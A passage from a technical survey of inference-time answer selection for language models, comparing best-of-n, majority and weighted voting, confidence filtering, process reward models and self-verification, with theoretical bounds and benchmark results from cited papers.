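The rarity of correct answers matters because ε² is an average over all the base model's samples. If 1% of the samples are correct, they carry only 1% of the weight in that average. Even if the reward model underrated every correct answer by 0.5, ε² would be only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 as long as it scored all the others perfectly, which gives ε = 0.05. A reward model that looks accurate on typical answers can therefore be almost useless on the rare correct ones that selection is supposed to find.

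This is a worst-case result. A particular reward model may do much better if its errors fall on answers that don't affect the choice.

### Why best-of-n must stop at the right N

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret with two terms. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, and with a maximum reward of 1, it is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the candidates become more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's. The second grows, because best-of-n can make an answer up to N times as likely, including answers that the reward model overrates. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up as follows:

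| N | Too few good candidates | Overoptimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 700 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

A total above 1 provides no guarantee, since regret can't exceed the maximum reward of 1. The figures illustrate the trade-off but don't forecast real regret. A developer who uses best-of-n can adjust only N, and changing N changes both terms.

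At the best N, the bound on best-of-n's regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for all rules shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model's error ten times smaller therefore lowers the best-of-n bound by a factor of 4.6 and the limit by a factor of 10. The paper proves that a better analysis could not improve the slower rate, because on some problems best-of-n does no better at any N. It also proves that on some problems the regret grows with √N.

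These bad cases arise only when the comparator raises the probability of some answers far more than others, relative to the base model. If it makes no answer more than about C times as likely as the base model does, well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the limit for all rules. This condition holds for questions with a right answer when the comparator is the base model with its wrong answers removed, because removing them makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor. The theory's case against best-of-n therefore mainly concerns tasks with degrees of quality, such as essays or proofs graded on their reasoning.

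### Separating the sample budget from the caution

The team's alternative is an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, which controls how far the algorithm trusts high scores, and works in these steps:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over the candidates equals 1.
3. Go through candidates one by one and accept each with a probability proportional to how far its score is above λ. Candidates below λ have no chance.
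4. Return the first one accepted. If the algorithm accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

Suppose four candidates have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.33, so the algorithm excludes the lowest-scoring candidate and aims to return the others with probabilities of 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-n would always return the candidate that scored 0.8. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the cutoff to 0.6, and the algorithm then always returns that candidate too. The smaller β is, the more the algorithm relies on the scores.

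The algorithm can make an answer at most about 1/β times as likely as before (with a maximum reward of 1), however large N is. More samples therefore make the calculation more accurate without giving rare errors more influence. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the algorithm is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the limit for all rules, for every sufficiently large N. Actual quality can still fall somewhat as N grows if it started above the guaranteed level.

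The right β depends on C and ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, β would be about 0.001 and the algorithm would need on the order of 1,000 samples. A developer usually doesn't know C and ε, so still has to tune β, but can tune it once and then use as many samples as the budget allows.

The team tested both methods with small open models on GSM8K, MATH and university-level questions in mathematics and chemistry, using four reward models. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. These are the results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with 8,192 candidates, as percentage changes relative to the accuracy of a single sample:

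| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-based | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-based | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n made the answers worse than no selection, and the new algorithm prevented this. With the strongest, best-of-n did better. The comparison favors the new algorithm, because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-n. The team reports that best-of-n performs about as well when N is tuned too, which fits the theory, since all these questions have right and wrong answers.

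The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. In some cases best-of-n kept improving as n grew. On one GSM8K question examined in detail, ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough candidates best-of-n would always be right. The risk of overoptimization therefore depends on the reward model and the task, and guarding against it can reduce accuracy when the reward model is good.

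### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier paper. They argue that average true reward is often the wrong goal. For essays or conversation, people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody observes a true numerical reward. Developers also train most reward models on such comparisons.

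The paper therefore measures success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a fresh sample from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. The reward model's pairwise error, ε_pw, is the chance that the reward model ranks two ordinary samples differently from the true preference, counting a mismatch over whether they tie as half an error.

The distance between the comparator and the base model is also measured in a new way, by the excess mass, E_M. This is the part of the comparator's probability that lies above a cap, set for each answer at M times its probability under the base model. On question C, a comparator that gives only correct answers makes each of them 100 times as likely as the base model does, so E_M is 0 when M is 100 and 1/2 when M is 50.

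Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of best-of-n in win rate is at most

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+E_N$$

Again, reducing one of these terms tends to increase the other. But this time the paper proves that for any selection rule, there are problems on which the regret is at least about as large as the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with the right N matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so no other rule can have a much better guarantee.

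The guarantee can still be weak. If a reward model ranks 1% of pairs wrongly, the first term is 0.1 at N = 10 and reaches 1 at N = 100, where the bound becomes useless. With 10% of pairs ranked wrongly, this happens at N = 10. Best-of-n may well do better in practice, because the bound is for the worst possible placement of errors. Optimal here means only that no rule can guarantee much more from the same information.

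Too large an N still causes overoptimization under these assumptions. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates, keeping the N/M with the highest scores, and returning one of those at random. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the system chooses at random from the top 100. As N grows, no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, and the regret is at most about E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N, a bound that does not increase with N.

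In the earlier heavy-tailed example, best-of-n peaked at an expected quality of about 0.9 and fell to 0.2 at 10,000 candidates. A random choice from the top tenth gives about 0.9 at 10,000 candidates and stays there, because most of the top tenth are good answers and few are huge errors. However, the developer has to choose M, just as a user of best-of-n has to choose N. The paper predicts that best-of-n will remain the usual method where quality doesn't need to hold up as N grows. It contains proofs but no experiments, so how well the top-fraction rule works with real reward models is an open question.

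### Which assumptions separate the two results

The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about three things:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against the base model |
| Reward model's error | Mean squared difference from the true reward | Share of pairs ranked differently |
| Distance to the comparator | Average probability ratio, C | Probability above a cap, E_M |
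| Best-of-n with the right N | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with N too large | Overoptimizes | Overoptimizes |

It matters whether the goal is a high average reward or a high win rate, because an average can depend heavily on a few very valuable answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 100 times as much as any other. A selection rule that misses it loses nearly all of the available reward, but its win rate hardly falls, because an answer better than 99% of samples already wins 99% of comparisons. To show that best-of-n falls short, Huang and colleagues use problems with rare, high-value answers, which have little effect on win rate.

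A small error on one measure does not imply a small error on the other. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n chooses the same answer and the pairwise error stays the same, but the squared error can become enormous. If many answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can reverse a large share of the comparisons while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high average reward, because rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another.

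When every answer is either right or wrong, maximizing win rate is the same as maximizing average reward, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. The win-rate result seems more relevant for conversation or creative writing, where people compare answers. The earlier result is more relevant when it matters how much better one answer is than another, for example if a model proposes several designs and one would save far more money than the rest.

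Under either set of assumptions, the developer can't find the right N from the reward model's score alone, because the score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. The developer also needs some questions with reliable answers or human ratings. Even then, as Huang and colleagues note, the N at which more candidates start to do harm may differ between questions. An N that is right on average would then be too large for some questions and too small for others.

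## Better selection rules applied to the same candidates

Once a system has drawn and scored its candidates, changing the rule that combines votes and scores takes almost no extra computation. The gains in accuracy are usually a few percentage points and vary a lot between models and tests. Some rules leave accuracy about the same and mainly save computation by cutting off weak candidates early.

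Majority voting ignores scores and best-of-n ignores votes, so most proposals combine the two.

### Adding up the scores

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that score-weighted voting converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average score, even if the scores are not normally distributed. They also argued informally that weighting raises the limit of majority voting whenever the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

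Score-weighted voting can do worse than majority voting even when the reward model is better than random. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time, one wrong answer 35% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time, and the reward model gives these three groups average scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Correct solutions average 0.6 and wrong ones about 0.55, so the reward model is better than random. Majority voting converges on the correct answer, but score-weighted voting converges on the common wrong one, whose frequency times average score is 0.28, compared with 0.27 for the correct answer. Weighting is only sure to preserve a correct majority if the correct answer's average score is at least as high as that of each common wrong answer.

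Score-weighted voting consistently beat majority voting in the 2024 experiments, but later results are more mixed. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compared selection rules on five benchmarks, with three small models, two reward models and 128 candidates per question. With the reward model ArmoRM, score-weighted voting beat majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 1.6 points. With the other reward model, GRM, it did worse than majority voting in 8 of the 15. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 76% to 36%. One possible cause is negative scores, which would make an answer's total fall with every extra vote. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

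### Voting among the winners of best-of-n

Best-of-n depends partly on luck, since a fresh set of candidates may have a different winner. On one multiple-choice mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time, and best-of-n with ArmoRM was right less than 80% of the time even with many candidates. For about 175 of 500 such problems, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right. If the correct answer is the most common winner, running best-of-n many times and voting among the winners would return it almost every time.

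Drawing new candidates for every run would be expensive, so Majority of the Bests reuses the same ones:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, with replacement, and record the final answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 10,000.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

An exact calculation can replace the random picks. If no scores are tied, the candidate with the i-th highest score wins a random set with probability

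$$\left(\frac{N-i+1}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{N-i}{N}\right)^m$$

The rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each candidate's weight depends only on its rank. With m = 1 all the weights are equal, which is majority voting. As m grows, the top candidate gets nearly all the weight and the rule turns into best-of-n. In the earlier example with six candidates, three ended in 12 with low scores, two ended in 15 with middling scores, and one ended in 18 with the highest score. The weights are:

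| m | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| 6 | 2% | 32% | 67% |

m has to be well below N. If m equals N, the top candidate appears in about 63% of the sets and wins all of them, so the rule just copies best-of-n. With N = 128 and m = 11 (roughly √N), it wins only 8% of the sets. Rakhsha and colleagues also tested an automatic way to choose m, which performed about as well as √N.

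An idealized version of the rule uses the true distribution of best-of-n's winners, estimated from 1,400 candidates per question. It beat best-of-n by 5 to 10 points on multiple-choice mathematics, depending on N. Using the same judge and 128 candidates, the practical version gained 3.9 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 5.3 with Llama-3.1-8B.

Across all 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark, the practical version with automatic m beat best-of-n in 23, tied in 2 and did slightly worse in 5, with an average gain of 3.5 points. However, best-of-n was often a weak baseline. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, it reached 51.6%, while majority voting reached 60.7% and both score-weighted voting and the new rule reached 62.9%. Compared with the best of the three older rules in each combination, the new rule's average gain was only 1.3 points. This comparison is a little harsh, since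 a developer wouldn't know beforehand which older rule would do best. With a newer reward model, Skywork, score-weighted voting beat the new rule in 5 of 15 combinations.

Majority of the Bests helps most when the correct answer is the most common winner but still loses often. It can do harm when the judge is good and correct answers are rare. On the invented question C, the model is right 1% of the time, so 128 candidates include a correct one 72% of the time, and best-of-n with a perfect judge would find it. Majority of the Bests with m = 11 would nearly always return a wrong answer, because a random set of 11 would usually contain no correct candidate.

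### Discarding rare answers before using the scores

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the system may submit k answers and gets credit for the best one. A larger k should make the task easier, but majority voting and best-of-n can both waste the extra submissions.

Majority voting submits the k most common answers. If k wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, it leaves the correct answer out however large N is. Weighting by score doesn't always fix this, even if the scores are perfect. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a 2% probability, while three half-right answers are each worth 0.5 and have a 10% probability. The weighted totals are 0.02 for the best answer and 0.05 for each of the others, so with k = 3 the system submits the three half-right answers.

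Best-of-n instead fails because, as N grows, the candidates include more rare answers that the reward model overrates, and these can take all k places. Di and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss grows in proportion to √(N/k) until it reaches a constant level, so k would have to grow as fast as N to keep the loss steady.

Best-of-Majority groups candidates by final answer, discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold α, and submits the k remaining answers with the highest reward-model scores. The threshold removes rare answers because the reward model's error on them can be large. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε², its error on an answer with probability π is at most ε/√π. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.5 for an answer that appears 1% of the time and 0.1 for one that appears 25% of the time.

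If the correct answer has probability p, the paper sets α at three quarters of p. With enough candidates, the worst-case regret is then at most roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{pk}}$$

where ε_opt is the error in the score of the correct answer itself. No rule can guarantee much better, and, as with the pessimistic variant of best-of-n, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. But a developer doesn't know p. If α is above p, more candidates only make it more certain that the filter removes the correct answer.

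Di and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3-4B and a mathematical reward model, using 2,000 candidates per question on GSM8K and 500 on the other two tests. These are the results when the system submits a single answer:

| Test | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Best-of-Majority, α = 0.5% | Best-of-Majority, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 87.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
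| GSM8K | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 86.2% |

The last column favours Best-of-Majority because it reports the best result from five thresholds tried on the test questions themselves. Its 3.4-point advantage on AIME amounts to a single problem. At a fixed threshold of 0.5%, the gains over the better of the older rules were 0.4, 0 and 1.8 points. The threshold can also hurt when k is large. With ten submissions per AIME problem, best-of-n solved 22 of 30, while Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 1.5% solved 18.

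### Weighting votes by the model's own confidence

A system can weight votes without a separate judge by using the probabilities the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define confidence at each position as

$$C=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

where the sum covers the k most likely tokens. Confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms for the others are then large negative numbers. With k = 2, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a confidence of 0.69, and 99% and 1% give 2.31.

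Averaging confidence over a whole solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. The team therefore also tried averaging it over the last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence) and over the least confident 10% of overlapping stretches. Their method, DeepConf, can weight each candidate's vote by confidence, either with all the candidates or after discarding the less confident ones.

With 512 candidates per question, weighting votes by average confidence alone changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.4 points. The weights were probably too similar to change the winning answer often. If a wrong answer has 300 votes and the correct one has 200, the correct answer's average confidence must be more than 1.5 times as high for it to win.

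Discarding candidates had a larger effect. This table compares majority voting with a weighted vote among the 10% of candidates (about 51) with the highest tail confidence. BRUMO and HMMT are university-run mathematics competitions.

| Test | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7% → 93.3% | 85.3% → 89.4% | 96.7% → 97.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 82.3% → 87.4% | 80.1% → 80.2% | 97.0% → 99.9% |
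| BRUMO 2025 | 93.2% → 93.3% | 93.3% → 91.2% | 86.7% → 89.4% |
| HMMT 2025 | 69.6% → 83.9% | 63.3% → 62.9% | 92.9% → 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.5% → 74.0% | 72.2% → 72.5% | no result |

The average gain was 5.5 points for DeepSeek-8B but only about half a point for the other two models. The filter fails when a model is most confident in its wrong solutions. Fu and colleagues call this a key limitation. Keeping the top 90% was safer, but it rarely changed accuracy much.

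Later tests found smaller effects. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepConf-style rules barely changed the result of majority voting with 128 candidates per question, a quarter as many as in the earlier test. The exception was keeping only the top 10%, which left about 13 votes and did worse. The paper attributes the weaker result to the smaller number of candidates. On tasks where an agent uses websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) found that the best DeepConf variant scored 43.8% and majority voting scored 43.2%. DeepConf also needs token probabilities, which developers can't always get from commercial models.

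Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that in four open-weight models, confidence rose more from beginning to end in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Their rule scores each solution by its average confidence plus this rise multiplied by a constant, β. It then averages the scores of the solutions that give the same answer and multiplies that average by the answer's number of votes raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, 300 votes count only 1.22 times as much as 200, so confidence can change the outcome more easily. The team reports that the rule outperformed existing selection rules on competition mathematics. Setting β requires a few questions with known answers.

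A system can also ask the model how confident it is in each answer and weight the votes accordingly. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano answered classification questions 16 times each, and votes weighted by its stated confidence beat plain votes. The paper calls this experiment illustrative. The plain votes came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the two rules were not choosing from the same candidates.

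### Saving computation

DeepConf saves computation more consistently than it raises accuracy. In the version that saves computation, the model first writes 16 complete solutions, which set a minimum confidence. The system abandons any later solution once its average confidence over a 2,048-token stretch falls below that minimum. It also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, a form of adaptive stopping.

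With a strict minimum, based on the most confident 10% of the first solutions, the method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting with 512 candidates. GPT-OSS-120B needed about 1.6 million tokens per AIME 2025 problem instead of 11 million, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. With a looser minimum, based on the top 90%, the method used 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.6 points.

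These savings are relative to a very large budget. The method needs 16 complete solutions before it can abandon weak ones, so it would save nothing for someone who takes only 16 votes.

### Giving the voters different strategies

Another approach is to make the candidates less alike, so that they repeat the same mistake less often. If two votes on a random question have an error correlation of ρ, then N votes average out errors about as well as

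$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. The correlation arises because some questions are harder for the model than others.

Giving voters different instructions might lower the correlation between their votes, but it can also make each voter less accurate, and a small loss of accuracy can cancel a large reduction in correlation. Suppose the model is right 69% of the time with its usual prompt, and eight votes with ρ = 0.3 are taken on questions with two possible answers. By a rough normal approximation, reducing ρ to 0.2 gains nothing if average accuracy also falls to 67%.

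What matters on each question is how the new prompt changes the balance between the correct answer and its strongest rival. Here are two invented questions, with half the votes from each prompt:

| Question | Usual prompt: correct, rival | New prompt: correct, rival | Mixture: correct, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40%, 50% | 35%, 10% | 37.5%, 30% |
| Second | 45%, 40% | 25%, 45% | 35%, 42.5% |

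The mixture fixes the first question, because the new prompt rarely leads to the same mistake, and spoils the second.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this idea in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition, with 50 olympiad-level problems. Each entry had five hours on one graphics processor. The standard system drew eight candidates from GPT-OSS-120B with the same prompt and gave slightly more weight to votes with lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Over 21 runs, it solved an average of 39.3 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

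The alternative prompts told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it. Replacing either three or five of the eight standard prompts gave a score of 40, and using each of the four prompts twice gave 38. Using one alternative strategy for all eight votes gave 36 to 39. A prompt that told the model to start with code scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

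The paper concludes that more diversity means worse performance, but the evidence is weak. Most configurations had only one run, and a single run would have to differ from the average by more than three points to stand out from ordinary variation. The results make a large gain from these prompts unlikely, but they can't rule out a gain or loss of a point or two.

Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at a temperature of 1 already makes errors as uncorrelated as possible. In support, the paper estimates ρ on individual problems and finds a negative value every time. However, its formula gives −1/(N − 1) whenever some votes are right and some are wrong, regardless of the model. That is −0.143 for eight votes and −0.5 for three, exactly the values the paper reports. The estimates therefore can't show how correlated the errors are.

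Changing the model made a much clearer difference. With eight votes, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved an average of 31 problems over three runs, about eight fewer than the larger model. Raising its votes to 32 lowered the score to 26 in one run, because each attempt then had less time and was less likely to succeed.

Training may be a better source of diversity than prompts. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) divides a reinforcement-learning budget among as many as 16 adapters, small sets of weights added to one base model, and pools their votes. It claims that this works better than using the whole budget to train one adapter. The method changes the distribution of answers, so it requires extra training runs as well as a vote.

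### How much of the gap to coverage the new rules close

The experiments with Best-of-Majority give the clearest comparison, because the same candidates were also used with ten submissions per question. If any of the ten is correct, a correct answer must have been among the candidates, so the best result with ten submissions is a lower bound on coverage:

| Test | Best older rule | Best-of-Majority, best α | Coverage |
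|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.4% | 87.4% | at least 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 56.7% | at least 73.3% |
| GSM8K | 83.6% | 86.2% | at least 93.3% |

The new rule closed at most 17% to 27% of the gap between the best older rule and coverage. The true share is probably smaller, because coverage may be higher than these bounds and the thresholds were the best ones for the test questions.

Confidence filtering sometimes does much better. With it, GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.9% on AIME 2025, which leaves almost no gap, and DeepSeek-8B recovered 14 points on HMMT. But the filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same HMMT problems by four points, so a developer needs questions with known answers to check whether it suits a particular model.

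The olympiad competition's organisers estimated that GPT-OSS-120B's coverage was about 45.5 of the 50 problems with 20 samples and 49 with 100. The standard system averaged 39.3, about six problems below the 20-sample estimate, and the best mixture of prompts gained less than one problem. Some of those six problems may be impossible for any selection rule to recover, because the system drew only eight candidates. Nitarach suggests that a verifier could recover part of the gap, but did not test one.

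## Better judges of candidate answers

A better judge could improve selection far more than a better selection rule. This assumes that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, that a correct answer is often among the candidates when the system returns a wrong one, and that developers can build judges that find it. All three assumptions hold on some tasks but not others, and judging the candidates often takes much more computation than writing them.

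### When checking is easier than solving

Solving a sudoku may require trying many combinations, but checking a finished one only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. For sudokus of arbitrary size, solving is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large puzzle, while checking is always fast. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it.

Many questions have no such shortcut. One AIME 2024 problem is to count the triples of nonnegative integers that satisfy two equations. Substitution can confirm that a particular triple works, but not that there are exactly 601 of them, so the judge has to follow the whole argument or redo the count. Factual questions are even harder to judge, because a model that hasn't learned the year of a treaty usually can't tell which of several proposed years is right.

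Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both kinds of task. They had models write 128 answers per question, had a model judge each answer once, and kept the answers it accepted or rated highly. On 3,610 factual questions, this filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one percentage point, whatever their size. On 288 four-by-four sudokus, it raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model from 8.8% to 25.8%.

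However, the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, even though a short program could check these puzzles without error. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that most models saw examples of checked mathematics in training but not of checked sudokus.

### Larger models judge better

*Mind the Gap* defines the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that survive filtering minus the accuracy of all the answers. A large gap is good here but bad elsewhere in this report, so "filtering gain" is a clearer name. The relative filtering gain is each question's gain divided by the difference between 100% and its original accuracy, averaged over questions. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, so the relative gain is 25%.

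On GSM8K and MATH, the relative gain rose with training computation for at least some ways of judging. The trend was clearest when the model reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gain grows in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, with a different slope for each model family. Almost no method helped the smallest models. The absolute gain showed no such trend, partly because better models make fewer errors to begin with.

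The team also found that a larger judge gave a larger gain with the same solver, while a more capable solver reduced the gain from a given judge because its mistakes were harder to detect. Similarly, a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass unit tests. The trend in relative gain suggests that judging kept pace with solving as these models grew, but the largest had 72 billion parameters and all date from 2024 or earlier.

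### Grading every step

An outcome reward model for mathematics trains on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. A process reward model trains on a label for each step, so it learns where a solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two using models derived from GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train the process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 99% and one at 20% give a score of 18%.

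On 500 MATH problems, best-of-n with the process reward model reached 78.2%. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process model's lead over both grew with n. The team then used recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
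|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model scored lower than voting on all three AP exams and higher only on the harder AMC competitions. The process model scored highest on all four sets of questions.

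The judge in this experiment was about as large as the solver. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the approximation that a model with P parameters needs about 2PT arithmetic operations to process T tokens, whether it reads or writes them. Scoring each solution once therefore roughly doubled the computation. Using the extra computation to collect 200 votes instead of 100 would probably have helped little, since the accuracy of voting levels off.

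The two reward models were trained on different data, which made the comparison uneven. The outcome model had about ten times as much, while the people labelling steps for the process model mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier process model had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. The model trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Part of the outcome model's weakness came from solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, which were marked correct because only the answer was checked. When the large process model labelled whole solutions instead, the outcome model improved but still did worse than the one trained on steps.

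Human step labels are expensive, so later work tries to do without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge that writes out its reasoning before it predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. Judgments that assess the steps accurately tend to predict the outcome correctly, so training reinforces them, and the judge learns to check steps that nobody has labelled. This relies on the validity of the steps determining whether the answer is correct. When a flawed solution reaches the correct answer by luck, the judge is rewarded for approving it.

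### Models that check their own answers

A model can also judge its own candidates, with no separate reward model. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The model wrote 200 candidates per question and checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. The system returned the candidate that passed the largest share of its checks. If the leading candidates were nearly tied but had different final answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

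| Test | Questions | One sample | Majority voting | Self-verification | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Self-verification closed between 20% and 57% of the gap between voting and coverage. On the AIME problem about triples, only one of the 200 candidates gave the correct answer, 601, while 124 answered 1. The correct candidate passed 98% of its checks, and no candidate that answered 1 passed more than 36%. This problem is like the invented question C, where majority voting fails however many answers are sampled but a good judge can succeed.

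Checking the candidates cost far more than generating them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure writes about 130 million tokens per AIME question, which costs about $650. The 200 candidates account for at most 1.6 million of those tokens, or about $8. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks cut the total to about $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks cut it to $12, but removed most of the advantage over voting on two of the tests. The procedure then answered 456 MATH questions correctly, fewer than voting did, and 119 LiveBench Math questions, one more than voting.

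Adding votes did not bring majority voting up to the level of self-verification. Going from 200 votes to 1,000 changed the number of correct answers by at most two on any test, and 10,000 votes did no better than 50 on AIME. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came close to self-verification with a single answer per question, getting 7 right on AIME and 131 on LiveBench Math.

In this experiment, accuracy on questions with at least one correct candidate rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool gives the judge more chances to mistake a wrong answer for a correct one. Zhao and colleagues explain that a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct solution that is clearly written and complete, which is easier to recognise. The trend held for up to 200 candidates, but overoptimization could still occur with larger pools or other judges.

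The results come from one run per test, and AIME had only 15 questions. Self-verification also doesn't work for every model. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried it on four tests, using Llama 3.3 70B and 100 candidates per question, accuracy was about 68%, the same as for a single sample.

One reason may be that models tend to approve wrong solutions. Zhao's team collected difficult cases from its experiments and asked other models to judge them without special instructions. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions as wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23% and o1-preview 69%. Taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Claude's figure to 18% and raised o1-preview's to 79%. Voting over verdicts, like voting over answers, favours whichever response the model gives most often. These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges.

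### Combining many weak judges

Judges that make different mistakes can correct one another. Suppose three judges each accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and 10% of candidates are correct. If the judges' errors are independent, each acceptance doubles the odds that an answer is correct, so an answer that all three accept has a 47% chance of being correct. If the judges always agree, three acceptances provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only 18%.

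Even a single model can provide some of this variety when given different instructions. Song and colleagues found that filtering improved Qwen-2-1.5B's results by 5.3 points with one way of judging, 2.8 points with another, and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

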